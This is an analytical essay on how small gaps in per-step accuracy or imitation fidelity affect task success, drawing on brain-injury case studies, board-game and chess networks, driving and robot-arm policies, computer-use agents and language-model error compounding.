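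Many healthy people have set off for an old address out of habit. LG's slip was unusual because he did not correct it on the way, even though he knew enough to do so. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* lists failures of monitoring and checking as one of five types of error that patients make in routine actions. Patients who make this type of error leave a task incomplete or repeat a step.

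Mild impairment may weaken the same process in healthy people. Shortly after someone presses a wrong key, electrodes on the scalp can detect a brief signal from the middle of the frontal lobes. *Alcohol Consumption Impairs Detection of Performance Errors in Mediofrontal Cortex* (Ridderinkhof et al., 2002) found that moderate doses of alcohol weakened this signal and that drinkers adjusted their behaviour less after an error. *Impairment of Error Monitoring Following Sleep Deprivation* (Tsai et al., 2005) found that the signal was also weaker after a night without sleep. These experiments are only indirect evidence about work, because a person who notices a wrong key press within a second can still overlook a missing document in a claim file for a week.

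The recovery model from earlier shows why slips and poor correction are worse together. Its formula for the share of time off course, ε/(ε + r), implies that

time off course / time on course = ε / r.

If slips become 1.5 times as common and recovery half as likely, this ratio triples (1.5 × 2 = 3). The table below shows the effect of each change, using illustrative numbers.

| Slips per step (ε) | Recovery per step (r) | Share of time off course |
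|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 25% | 3.8% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 5.7% |
| 1.5% | 2% | 43% |

In the fourth row, both abilities have declined, but the person is still on course 94 percent of the time. In many jobs that would be only a nuisance. The last row looks more like EVR's life. If this person took a test in which the examiner set a fresh problem at every step, the test would measure only slips. The score would fall from 99 percent to 98.5, which a psychologist would probably call normal, even though recovery had fallen from 50 percent to 2.

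### Managing money with mild cognitive impairment

*Mild cognitive impairment* is a diagnosis for people, usually older, whose memory or thinking has measurably declined but who remain largely independent. This is almost the reverse of EVR's case, because tests detect a deficit but the person mostly copes.

Managing money is a useful test of how well people with near-normal test scores cope, because it combines arithmetic, memory and planning over months. *Let Us Talk Money* reviewed studies that asked patients or people close to them about money problems. It found that 15 of 18 studies reported more problems among people with mild cognitive impairment than among healthy people. The problems ranged from simple tasks, such as calculating change, to complex ones, such as managing a budget or business affairs.

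Most of the effect sizes the reviewers could calculate were medium, which by a common convention means 0.5 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an effect of that size means about 31 percent of people with the diagnosis have fewer money problems than the average healthy person. The diagnosis would therefore raise the chance of money problems but would not predict them well for a particular person.

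Reports can understate a patient's problems if the patient doesn't notice an unpaid bill, or overstate them if a worried relative notices every one. Direct tests avoid these errors. *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living* reviews three studies that tested seven areas of financial skill, including understanding a bank statement. Patients had lower total scores than healthy people in all three. The review also describes a study in which two measures of everyday function showed differences between patients and healthy people, but a third, a well-known questionnaire, did not, whether patients or their relatives filled it in. The same people can therefore seem impaired or unimpaired in everyday life depending on the measure.

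None of this supports the idea that a mild loss makes a person nearly useless. But these studies leave out the people whose losses have had the worst consequences, because someone who can no longer live independently would normally be diagnosed with dementia rather than mild cognitive impairment. In one study in the review, people with mild cognitive impairment declined faster in everyday function over three years than healthy people did.

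### How small are the deficits?

An able person can decline a lot and still get a "normal" score. Tranel and colleagues use the conventional definition of impairment, a score at least two standard deviations below the normal average, which is 30 points on an IQ scale. Blair and Cipolotti's patient, J.S., was an electrical engineer who became violent after a head injury and could no longer keep a job. His verbal IQ was 98 and his performance IQ 92, both average. A reading test used to estimate IQ before an injury put his at about 123. If that estimate is roughly right, he had lost 25 to 31 points and still tested as average.

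Tests can also measure the wrong ability. J.S. failed four out of seven tests of frontal-lobe function. Another patient, C.L.A., failed seven out of seven but behaved normally towards other people. J.S. performed normally on a version of the gambling task that exposes the problem in most patients like EVR. Different losses can evidently lead to similar trouble at work, so no single extra test would detect them all.

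Tests predict everyday errors better when the injury is severe and the tests cover several abilities. In *Cognitive Deficits Underlying Error Behavior on a Naturalistic Task*, researchers filmed 45 adults with severe brain injuries cooking in their own kitchens. Those with poorer attention, memory and executive function left out more steps and took longer.

EVR's deficit was probably large, but the standard tests hardly measured it. Patients with similar damage do clearly worse than healthy people on the gambling task, and in the recovery model a small decline in both abilities does not produce a collapse like his. His case is therefore poor evidence for the hypothesis, which is about small losses with large consequences, and better evidence that a serious loss can look small on tests.

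The way researchers find such patients also exaggerates how often this happens. Eslinger and Damasio wrote about EVR because his life had fallen apart, and a similar patient who went quietly back to work would have been less likely to become a case study. Tranel and colleagues chose their patients by the location of the damage and found a clear but not dramatic difference, though a single trip to a mall cannot show the effects of years of poor decisions. We don't know how many people with EVR's injury keep their jobs.

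Some people with real deficits keep working because habit or other people compensate for those deficits. Familiar and unfamiliar tasks seem to draw on different abilities. *Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance* cites a study of stroke patients in which success at making coffee correlated with knowledge of objects and skilled movement, while success at fixing a video recorder correlated with mechanical problem-solving. A patient could therefore manage a long-established routine but fail when the job changes.

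Helpers can make an even larger difference. In the last row of the recovery table, the person slips at 1.5 percent of steps, recovers at only 2 percent, and spends 43 percent of the time off course. If a colleague corrects the problem at half of the steps where something is wrong, that share falls to about 3 percent. One person could therefore lose a job over a deficit that hardly affects another who works beside an attentive colleague.

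## How does performance change as copies of players, drivers and robot operators become more faithful?

Imitation-trained agents allow a more direct test of the hypothesis than experiments with alcohol. Researchers can give a person a measured dose, but nobody knows how large a gap between a copy and its demonstrator that dose corresponds to. With agents, a builder can train several copies of the same demonstrator, measure how closely each one matches the recordings, and then see how well each one does the task.

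Builders cannot change fidelity in isolation. They change it by using a larger network, more recordings or more computation. If performance then improves, the cause may be the closer match or some other effect of the change. If each tenfold increase in recordings makes a copy only slightly more faithful, performance can rise slowly with data but steeply with fidelity.

### Go and chess

An early and careful curve of performance against fidelity comes from board games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. Part of AlphaGo was a network that learned to copy human moves from about 28 million positions in online games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan (a higher number is better). On new positions, the network predicted the human move 57 percent of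 the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program.

The researchers then played versions of this network against a reference version. Each network chose its moves without looking ahead. In the table, "filters" are the pattern detectors in a layer, so more filters make a larger network.

| Network | Agreement with human moves | Games won against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% |
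| 192 filters (same design as the reference) | 55.4% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% |
| 256 filters, averaging over 8 rotations and reflections of the board | 57.0% | 69% |
| 192 filters, same averaging, less information about the position | 55.7% | 32% |

In the first three rows, the share of games won nearly doubles as agreement rises by 1.3 percentage points. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so this is about one more matching move per player per game. Part of this steep rise comes from the scoring, because a slightly stronger player builds up a small lead over many moves and is credited with the whole win. On the rating scale used for Go and chess, the difference between the first and third networks is about 220 points, or roughly one amateur rank. This is a clear improvement, but players one rank apart can both be good.

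The last two rows show that agreement is an unreliable guide to strength. Averaging over eight views of the board raised agreement by 1.1 points, nearly as much as doubling the number of filters, but added only two points to the win rate. The network in the last row matched human moves slightly more often than the reference and still lost two games in three. The researchers varied the network's design, which changed both fidelity and strength, though not always together.

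The copy was also useful while it was still far from exact. It disagreed with strong players on more than 40 percent of moves, but without any lookahead it won 55 percent of its games against Pachi, a leading open-source Go program ranked 2 dan amateur. The people it copied were at least four ranks higher, so it had lost much of their skill but still played competently. Many of the disagreements must have been harmless, since a Go position often has several good moves.

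In the full AlphaGo program, the network only suggested moves for a search to examine. The first three networks won 53, 50 and 55 percent of their games in this setup, so the steep curve almost disappeared. Larger networks took longer to run, which offset some of their advantage, and the search could probably also reject many of the weaker network's bad suggestions.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained to copy Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through many possible continuations. The transformers chose a move from the current position without searching. The paper compares two ways of training them. In behavioural cloning, the network learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move. In the other method, it learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning, either from a position (a state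 value) or after a particular move (an action value), and then played the move with the highest estimated chance.

The next table compares small networks trained on the same million games. To solve a puzzle, a network had to find every move of the solution. The networks predicted action values unless marked otherwise.

| Network | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
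| Convolutional network instead of a transformer | 37.6% | 17.3% |
| Transformer with 4 layers | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| Transformer with 2 layers | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| State values | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| Transformer with 8 layers | 60.7% | 79.5% |
| Standard version | 63.0% | 83.3% |

Over this range, each extra point of agreement went with about 2.6 more points on the puzzles. Puzzle scores rose gradually, with no threshold, and a network that chose Stockfish's move only half the time solved half the puzzles. As with Go, the researchers changed the design or the training target, which changed other things along with agreement.

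The behavioural clone chose Stockfish's best move almost as often as the state-value network did, but its puzzle-solving rate was 12 percentage points lower. When the two trained on equal amounts of data and played each other, the clone trailed by about 260 rating points, which corresponds to scoring less than a fifth of the available points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that much of the difference arises because a clone learns which move the expert chose but not how bad the other moves were. When it misses the best move, it is less likely to find a decent second choice, so its errors are more damaging.

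The usefulness of the largest network, which was trained on action values from ten million games, depended greatly on its opponent. It solved 95.4 percent of puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish, and earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But in a tournament between programs, it finished about 410 rating points behind the version of Stockfish it had copied, a gap at which Stockfish would score more than 90 percent of the points against it. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It kept no memory of its plan, so it could switch between two winning plans without completing either, and the small chance of a blunder on each move added up. The researchers had to let Stockfish help choose its moves in these positions.

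The card game Hanabi shows more clearly which choices a clone gets wrong. Players cannot see their own cards, so they cooperate by giving each other hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) trained a clone on 1,700 games between people. The clone learned the common conventions, which appeared often in the recordings. On habits specific to human players, its figures differed from the human ones by tens of percentage points. For instance, both people and the clone sometimes played a card that nobody had hinted at, but they did so in different situations. This supports Branwen's suggestion that errors cluster in rare decisions, at least for small data sets. A clone trained on far more games might learn these habits too.

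### Driving

Most moments of a drive require no decision, so an agent can predict a recorded drive very well without being able to drive. Suppose a car waits for 30 seconds at a red light, and the agent predicts the driver's action ten times a second. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is right 299 times out of 300, but on the road it would repeat its own last action and never set off. Imitation-trained agents do learn such shortcuts. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) cites research on the "inertia problem", in which a driving agent learns from its recordings that a stopped car usually stays stopped. Open-loop tests, which compare the agent's predictions with a recorded drive, also hide drift, because a person kept the recorded car in its lane.

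*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing the test recordings and the error measure more carefully made the offline results considerably more informative. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that this remedy does not carry over to harder tests, where two measures designed to predict driving success had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with an overall driving score in simulation. The paper suggests that these measures had worked before because the earlier tests were very simple. Its own new measure reached 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation between models unexplained.

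A study from Waymo, the self-driving car company, found a much closer relation. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and the team used seven computing budgets spanning more than a hundredfold range. Prediction loss fell smoothly as the budget grew.

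They then gave models from this series a planned route and tested them in closed loop. Each simulated scene lasted 30 seconds and required 300 actions. The number of failed scenes also fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, which here means that each tenfold increase in computation removed about the same fraction of the avoidable failures. The models did not suddenly begin to drive well at any particular level of fidelity.

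Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo contrast this with earlier studies, including work by Dauner and others in 2023, in which good results on recordings did not carry over to driving. Those studies compared models with different designs and training methods, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale, so both results can be right. The pattern was the same for the simulated walking figure. Imitation loss distinguished poor copies from good ones of the same design but was unreliable when the designs differed.

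The Waymo result is weaker evidence about usefulness than it first seems, because the test measures fidelity over a whole scene as well as good driving. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it got much further, or much less far, than the human driver had, so a safe drive at a different pace could fail. This makes it less surprising that results on the test improve along with fidelity at single steps. The results also depend on more than the raw copy, because before each action the system generated 128 possible plans and chose one close to the others, with an adjustment to make every model about equally assertive.

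Other recent studies also found gradual improvement. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Naumann and others in which both open-loop and closed-loop results improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data gave roughly the same gain. The kind of data also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and others in which adding rare scenarios helped more than randomly adding more of the same kind of driving.

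### Robot arms that never start

Testing policies on recordings instead of a real robot would save robot builders a lot of work, since someone has to watch each real trial and reset the scene by hand. However, the early evidence for this approach was discouraging. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) compared versions of a policy saved at different points in training. On one task, the best version succeeded 80.7 percent of the time, while the version with the lowest validation loss (error on held-out recordings) succeeded 2.7 percent of the time. On another, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 percent. More validation data did not help. Success rates were unstable between versions saved close together, which explains some of the gap, but success often kept rising while the loss got worse, so the loss was also a poor measure of success.

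Cowling looked for the reasons using a real, low-cost robot arm. The task was to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four well-known types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real trials.

More demonstrations helped every policy, but the gains shrank as the number grew. For example, a policy called ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Prediction error fell over the same range, so within each type of policy, lower error went with greater success. But among copies trained on the same recordings, those with lower error did no better. Fidelity was correlated with success in this experiment because more data improved both.

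Across policy types, lower error went with worse performance. The most faithful policy in the study, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 trials out of 110. In 96 percent of its trials, the arm never left its resting position. The people who recorded the demonstrations had paused before moving, and the policy learned to pause too. While the arm was still, the camera image stayed the same, so the policy kept pausing. In the recovery model, this means r was close to zero at the first step. Cutting the idle seconds from the start of the recordings raised success from 2 trials in 40 to 34 in 70.

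Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault, because the person in them always moved eventually. The fault accounts for almost all of the difference between two other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, each trained on 200 demonstrations.

| | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted joint positions | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success when the arm started to move | 71% | 73% |
| Success in all trials | 38% | 73% |

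Four copies of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their prediction errors differed by about 1 percent. Among the trials in which the arm moved, prediction error was a good guide to SmolVLA's success across all its training sets.

These results support part of the hypothesis. A tiny difference in fidelity can decide whether a robot works, if it affects a step that everything else depends on. But the results also show that reducing the average gap can be the wrong goal. Deleting a few idle seconds from each recording would have improved Diffusion Policy more than a year spent lowering its average error.

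The choice of fidelity measure also affects whether copies appear to become more or less faithful. Two of the policies, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, learn by repairing demonstrations that the training program has deliberately corrupted, and their loss measures the error in those repairs. During training, this loss rose two- to fivefold on held-out demonstrations, while the error in the actions the policies finally produced stayed level or fell by up to 29 percent.

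### Larger robot models

Larger data sets give smoother curves. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. They first trained each model to predict how the person's wrists and fingers would move, then trained it further on demonstrations by a person controlling the robot, usually only 100 per task. The five tasks included rolling up a shirt, taking a single card from a deck, and moving liquid between two tubes with a syringe.

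The error in predicting human movements followed the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D),

where ln is the natural logarithm and D is the amount of video. (The paper describes D as the number of hours, but the formula gives sensible values only if D is in thousands of hours.) From 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error fell from about 0.024 to 0.015. Over the same range, average task completion by the robot rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.71. So an error about three-eighths smaller went with more than twice the performance, and the curve showed no threshold and no sign of levelling off.

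Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error strongly predicts what the robot can do. However, they compared only five amounts of video, and both the error and the completion score changed with the amount. Cowling's experiment showed that such a correlation can be almost perfect even if fidelity does not predict performance among copies trained on equal amounts of data. The completion score also gives credit for unfinished work, even when that work is of no use to the user. On the fruit task, a robot that picked up the tongs but never got hold of the fruit scored 0.4.

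*IronMind* (2026) also found that prediction error fell smoothly as data increased, up to 10,000 hours. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compared models trained on between 300 and 30,000 hours of data. Most of 20 groups of skills improved, but some got worse with one increase in data before getting better with another.

A smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular tasks. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that robot performance improved smoothly with every hour of human video added to the training of its model DYNA-2, up to a million hours. The results below are from topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

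| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, but the robot's ability to turn the key appears all at once somewhere between 100,000 and a million hours. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and counts equally, it accounts for about six of the last eight points of improvement. A key has to fit into a narrow slot, so a hand that gets steadily more accurate could fail every time until it is accurate enough. This is the pass-mark kind of nonlinearity, with the slot's size as the pass mark. The hypothesis is wrong for someone with 14 different jobs to do, but close to right for someone who needs a robot to open lockboxes, because nine-tenths of the progress in accuracy might have been useless to them.

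### How often do the best copies succeed?

Success rates on real robots depend heavily on the task and the number of trials. *GlanceWAM* (2026) compared three policies, each trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on several kinds of task. The table gives the main results.

| Policy and task | Trials per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
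| GlanceWAM, average of all tasks | 50 | 79.2% |
| π0.5, same tasks | 50 | 69.6% |
| Fast-WAM, same tasks | 50 | 48.0% |
| VLAct, short tasks with one arm | 10 | 92.5% |
| VLAct, clearing a table (several steps, partial credit) | 10 | 86.6% |
| VLAct, tasks that need two arms | 10 | 72.0% |

Coordinating two arms seems to reduce success more than doing several steps in a row, though partial credit makes the table-clearing task look easier than it was. GlanceWAM stacked cups in 94 percent of trials with one arm and 84 percent with two. That is a modest loss for a harder version of the same job, and the policy was still useful.

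Ten trials are too few to estimate a robot's reliability precisely. A robot that succeeds in nine out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 60 to 98 percent. With 45 successes in 50, the range is still 79 to 96 percent. Even a robot that succeeds 50 times in a row may have a true failure rate of several percent.

The most careful trials are in the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which reports 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing. The institute trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks and compared them with policies trained on a single task.

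Some of the tests were long tasks that were not in the general models' training data, such as laying a breakfast table, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle and slicing an apple. Complete success was rare. The single-task policy never laid the breakfast table, while the general model sometimes did after further training on that task. On the rotor and apple tasks, the general model always completed at least part of the job, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it. In simulations of such long tasks, the models completed more of each task as the researchers added training data, again without a threshold.

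Success rates were low partly because the researchers made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed only about half the time. They did this because two policies are difficult to tell apart when both nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The success rates can be used to rank policies, but not to estimate how reliable a robot would be on an ordinary job.

The Toyota tests included another robot that often failed to start moving. A general model, further trained to turn a cup upside down in simulation, succeeded in only 33.5 percent of 200 trials, and in 89 trials the robot never moved from its initial position. The model's earlier training had covered hundreds of tasks, so a large and varied set of demonstrations does not by itself remove the fault.

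The company Generalist reports higher figures. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that more pretraining raised average success on real robots, and that the best results, up to 99 percent in certain cases, also needed many demonstrations of the particular task. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports that Generalist's next model, GEN-1, also reaches up to 99 percent on some tasks, but its training included reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure copy. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a cloned robot policy's success from 43.4 to 75.1 percent.

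Generalist's latest model, GEN-1.5, suggests that greater fidelity can also make new tasks easier to learn. IoT Tech News reports that the model's error in predicting the next action kept falling through eight months of training, while the number of training updates it needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens, and finally to a single update on one minute of data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate on short tasks of 59 percent when the model had only seen a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83 percent after ten updates on five minutes of data. A small gain in fidelity might therefore do little for a robot's success at a familiar task but greatly reduce the training it needs to learn a new one.

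### Video games and computer use

Video games make it easy to record people making many decisions a second. *NitroGen* (2026) trained an agent by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. *AceAction-5M* (2026) collected about 5,180 hours of play along with the players' keyboard and mouse actions. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) used behavioural cloning on only 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations. It contrasts this with about 22,000 hours for Game-TARS, a rival agent, but cautions that the figures don't come from a controlled comparison of how efficiently the agents learn. Hours of play are therefore a poor guide to how fidelity relates to skill when the players, games and underlying models all differ.

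These agents take so many steps that they must recover from most of their errors. Much of the play in *AceAction-5M* has 16 actions a second, or 960 a minute. At that pace, one uncorrectable error per 1,000 steps would spoil most minutes of play. But a player whose aim is slightly off can correct it a sixteenth of a second later, so most small aiming errors have almost no effect. A wrong turn or a wasted grenade is harder to undo.

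Computer-use agents read the screen and click and type to carry out a task. Fewer of their steps are harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that behavioural cloning works well for predicting the next few actions, but that errors often compound on long tasks that require the agent to recover, explore and check its work.

*ANCHOR* (2026) measured how success grows with the number of demonstrations. It trained a small general-purpose model on demonstrations generated by a program and tested it on OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop computer tasks.

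| Demonstrations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93% |
| 300 | 5.14% |
| 1,000 | 7.94% |
| 1,000, plus 600 from a different operating system | 9.95% |

*ANCHOR* varied the number of demonstrations rather than fidelity itself. The first 300 demonstrations added 1.4 percentage points per hundred, and the next 700 added 0.4 per hundred. A second model improved from 0.47 to 7.01 percent with 1,000 demonstrations. These curves rise gradually and are already flattening, but they cover only low success rates. People complete about 72 percent of OSWorld tasks, according to *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), so the results cannot show whether usefulness rises suddenly as a copy approaches human level.

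Stronger computer-use agents depart from simple copying in different ways. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trained its agents only on demonstrations, but other programs generated them, and automatic checks scored each one for correctness, efficiency and proper handling of critical steps. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. After each round of training, its developers find the tasks the model still fails and use them to choose the demonstrations and practice tasks for the next round. Targeting the errors that stop the agent from finishing may remove them faster than improving fidelity in general would.

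## How does a language model's accuracy per step turn into finished tasks?

A language model takes a step every time it writes a token, so even a short letter takes several hundred steps. For a model fresh from pretraining, the obvious measure of fidelity is log loss on unseen text. This measures how much probability the model gives to the real next token, not how often it makes an error. In Pachocki's figures, the loss falls from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the real next token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. An insurance agent that gave so little probability to the handler's real choices would be worrying. But most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, so most of a language model's misses do no harm, and the loss doesn't show how many are harmful.

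### Prediction loss and ability

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. OpenAI measured each model's loss after pretraining, on the same unseen code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

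If ability followed loss closely, it should have started to grow much faster at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no such speed-up in two broad indexes of ability. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and progress in this can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning does not reduce the loss, although it greatly helps a model solve problems.

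Current models are not trained by imitation alone, which weakens the link further. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period must have come from later training and from reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this effect for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95 percent interval 35 to 75). So about half of the progress came without better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

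Measured progress also depends on the type of test. The research group Epoch AI found that models' ability began to grow faster at about the time developers used more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length. One of its four measures, from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. These limits give a model less chance to find and fix its mistakes.

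The sudden fall in loss is also in doubt. OpenAI's test set is small, the company changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. However, Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes a pure artefact less likely. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the fall to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of research at once. If that is right, ability grew for years while fidelity to text did not improve, then kept growing at much the same rate while fidelity improved quickly, so no single curve can convert one into the other.

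### Smooth gains and sudden success

As language models get larger, their scores on a particular task often stay near zero and then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

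| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As a model's accuracy per token rises, the number of wrong tokens in its ten-token answers falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays close to zero at first and then rises sharply. Nothing special happens inside the model at 80 percent accuracy. The success rate also rises faster and faster as log loss falls. If the loss on the right answer averages L bits per token, the model produces all ten tokens with probability 2^(−10L), so cutting L from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 25 to 50 percent.

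According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted many of the supposed jumps in ability with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps could exist. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes their claim that the abilities "evaporate" when the measure changes. It also criticises their check on a large collection of tests for counting a result as emergent only if it passed a very strict cut-off.

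The argument is about how models change, but a user cares about whether the output is useful. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that job. The jump in usefulness is real even if the model improved smoothly, and it is an example of the pass-mark kind of nonlinearity. A translation with one wrong word in ten may still be worth having, so the middle column is a better guide for translation.

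### Must long answers fail?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same kind of multiplication to argue that models that write one token at a time would be hopeless at long tasks, however good they are at short ones. He reasoned that if every token carries an independent risk of error, the chance that an answer is still correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

Recent results are hard to reconcile with this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini 4 Neon wrote nearly 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question on average and answered 96.8 percent of the questions correctly. If one bad token ruined an answer, the model's error rate would have to be about three in a million per token. It is much more likely that most slips don't affect the answer or that the model corrects them.

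Arbuzov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make both points. Later tokens often revise earlier ones, which the simple formula does not allow. They also argue that only a small share of tokens, the *key tokens*, hold a long text together. If an answer has n tokens and k of them are key, then

chance of a correct answer ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others.

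Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and every other token has a one in 100,000 chance. The model gets the whole answer right about 81 percent of the time. If the answer were ten times as long and errors were spread evenly over all tokens, the success rate would fall to 12 percent. But if the number of key tokens grew only with the square root of the length, the longer answer would have about 63 of them, and the model would succeed about 48 percent of the time.

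The weak point is the assumption that key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. This is plausible for an essay, where a few decisions about the argument settle most of what follows, but it fails when the task is to add up 1,000 figures, because every figure affects the total. In that case LeCun's formula is roughly right again, unless the model checks its work.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to go back and correct its mistakes, because it rewards a correct final answer no matter how many false starts come before it. Imitating finished documents gives a model less practice at this, because writers usually remove their false starts.

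*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that the harmful errors may come from attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to find the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. It hypothesizes that attention becomes imprecise when the text contains many similar tokens, as in long arithmetic. It derives a formula for the error rate from this hypothesis, and the formula agreed with the observed errors of DeepSeek and Gemini models in several cases. In some of these cases the researchers had given the model the exact procedure, so the errors can't have come from lacking it.

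### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task in which the final result depends on every step. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. On each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers, added them to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers supplied the plan and the facts, so the model only had to repeat the same easy operation.

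They first worked out how far a given accuracy should take a model that never corrects itself. If its accuracy per step is p, the longest task it can finish with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

This is the formula for error-free runs, solved for the number of steps. The table gives the task length at which the success rate is one half, and the success rate on a 500-step task.

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Success on a 500-step task |
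|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99.0 to 99.1 percent adds about eight steps to the length of task a model can finish, while raising it from 99.8 to 99.9 percent adds about 347. Both gains look equally trivial on a chart of accuracy in short tests, which is the illusion in the paper's title. A developer who saw only that chart might conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even as the length of task the model could finish was doubling.

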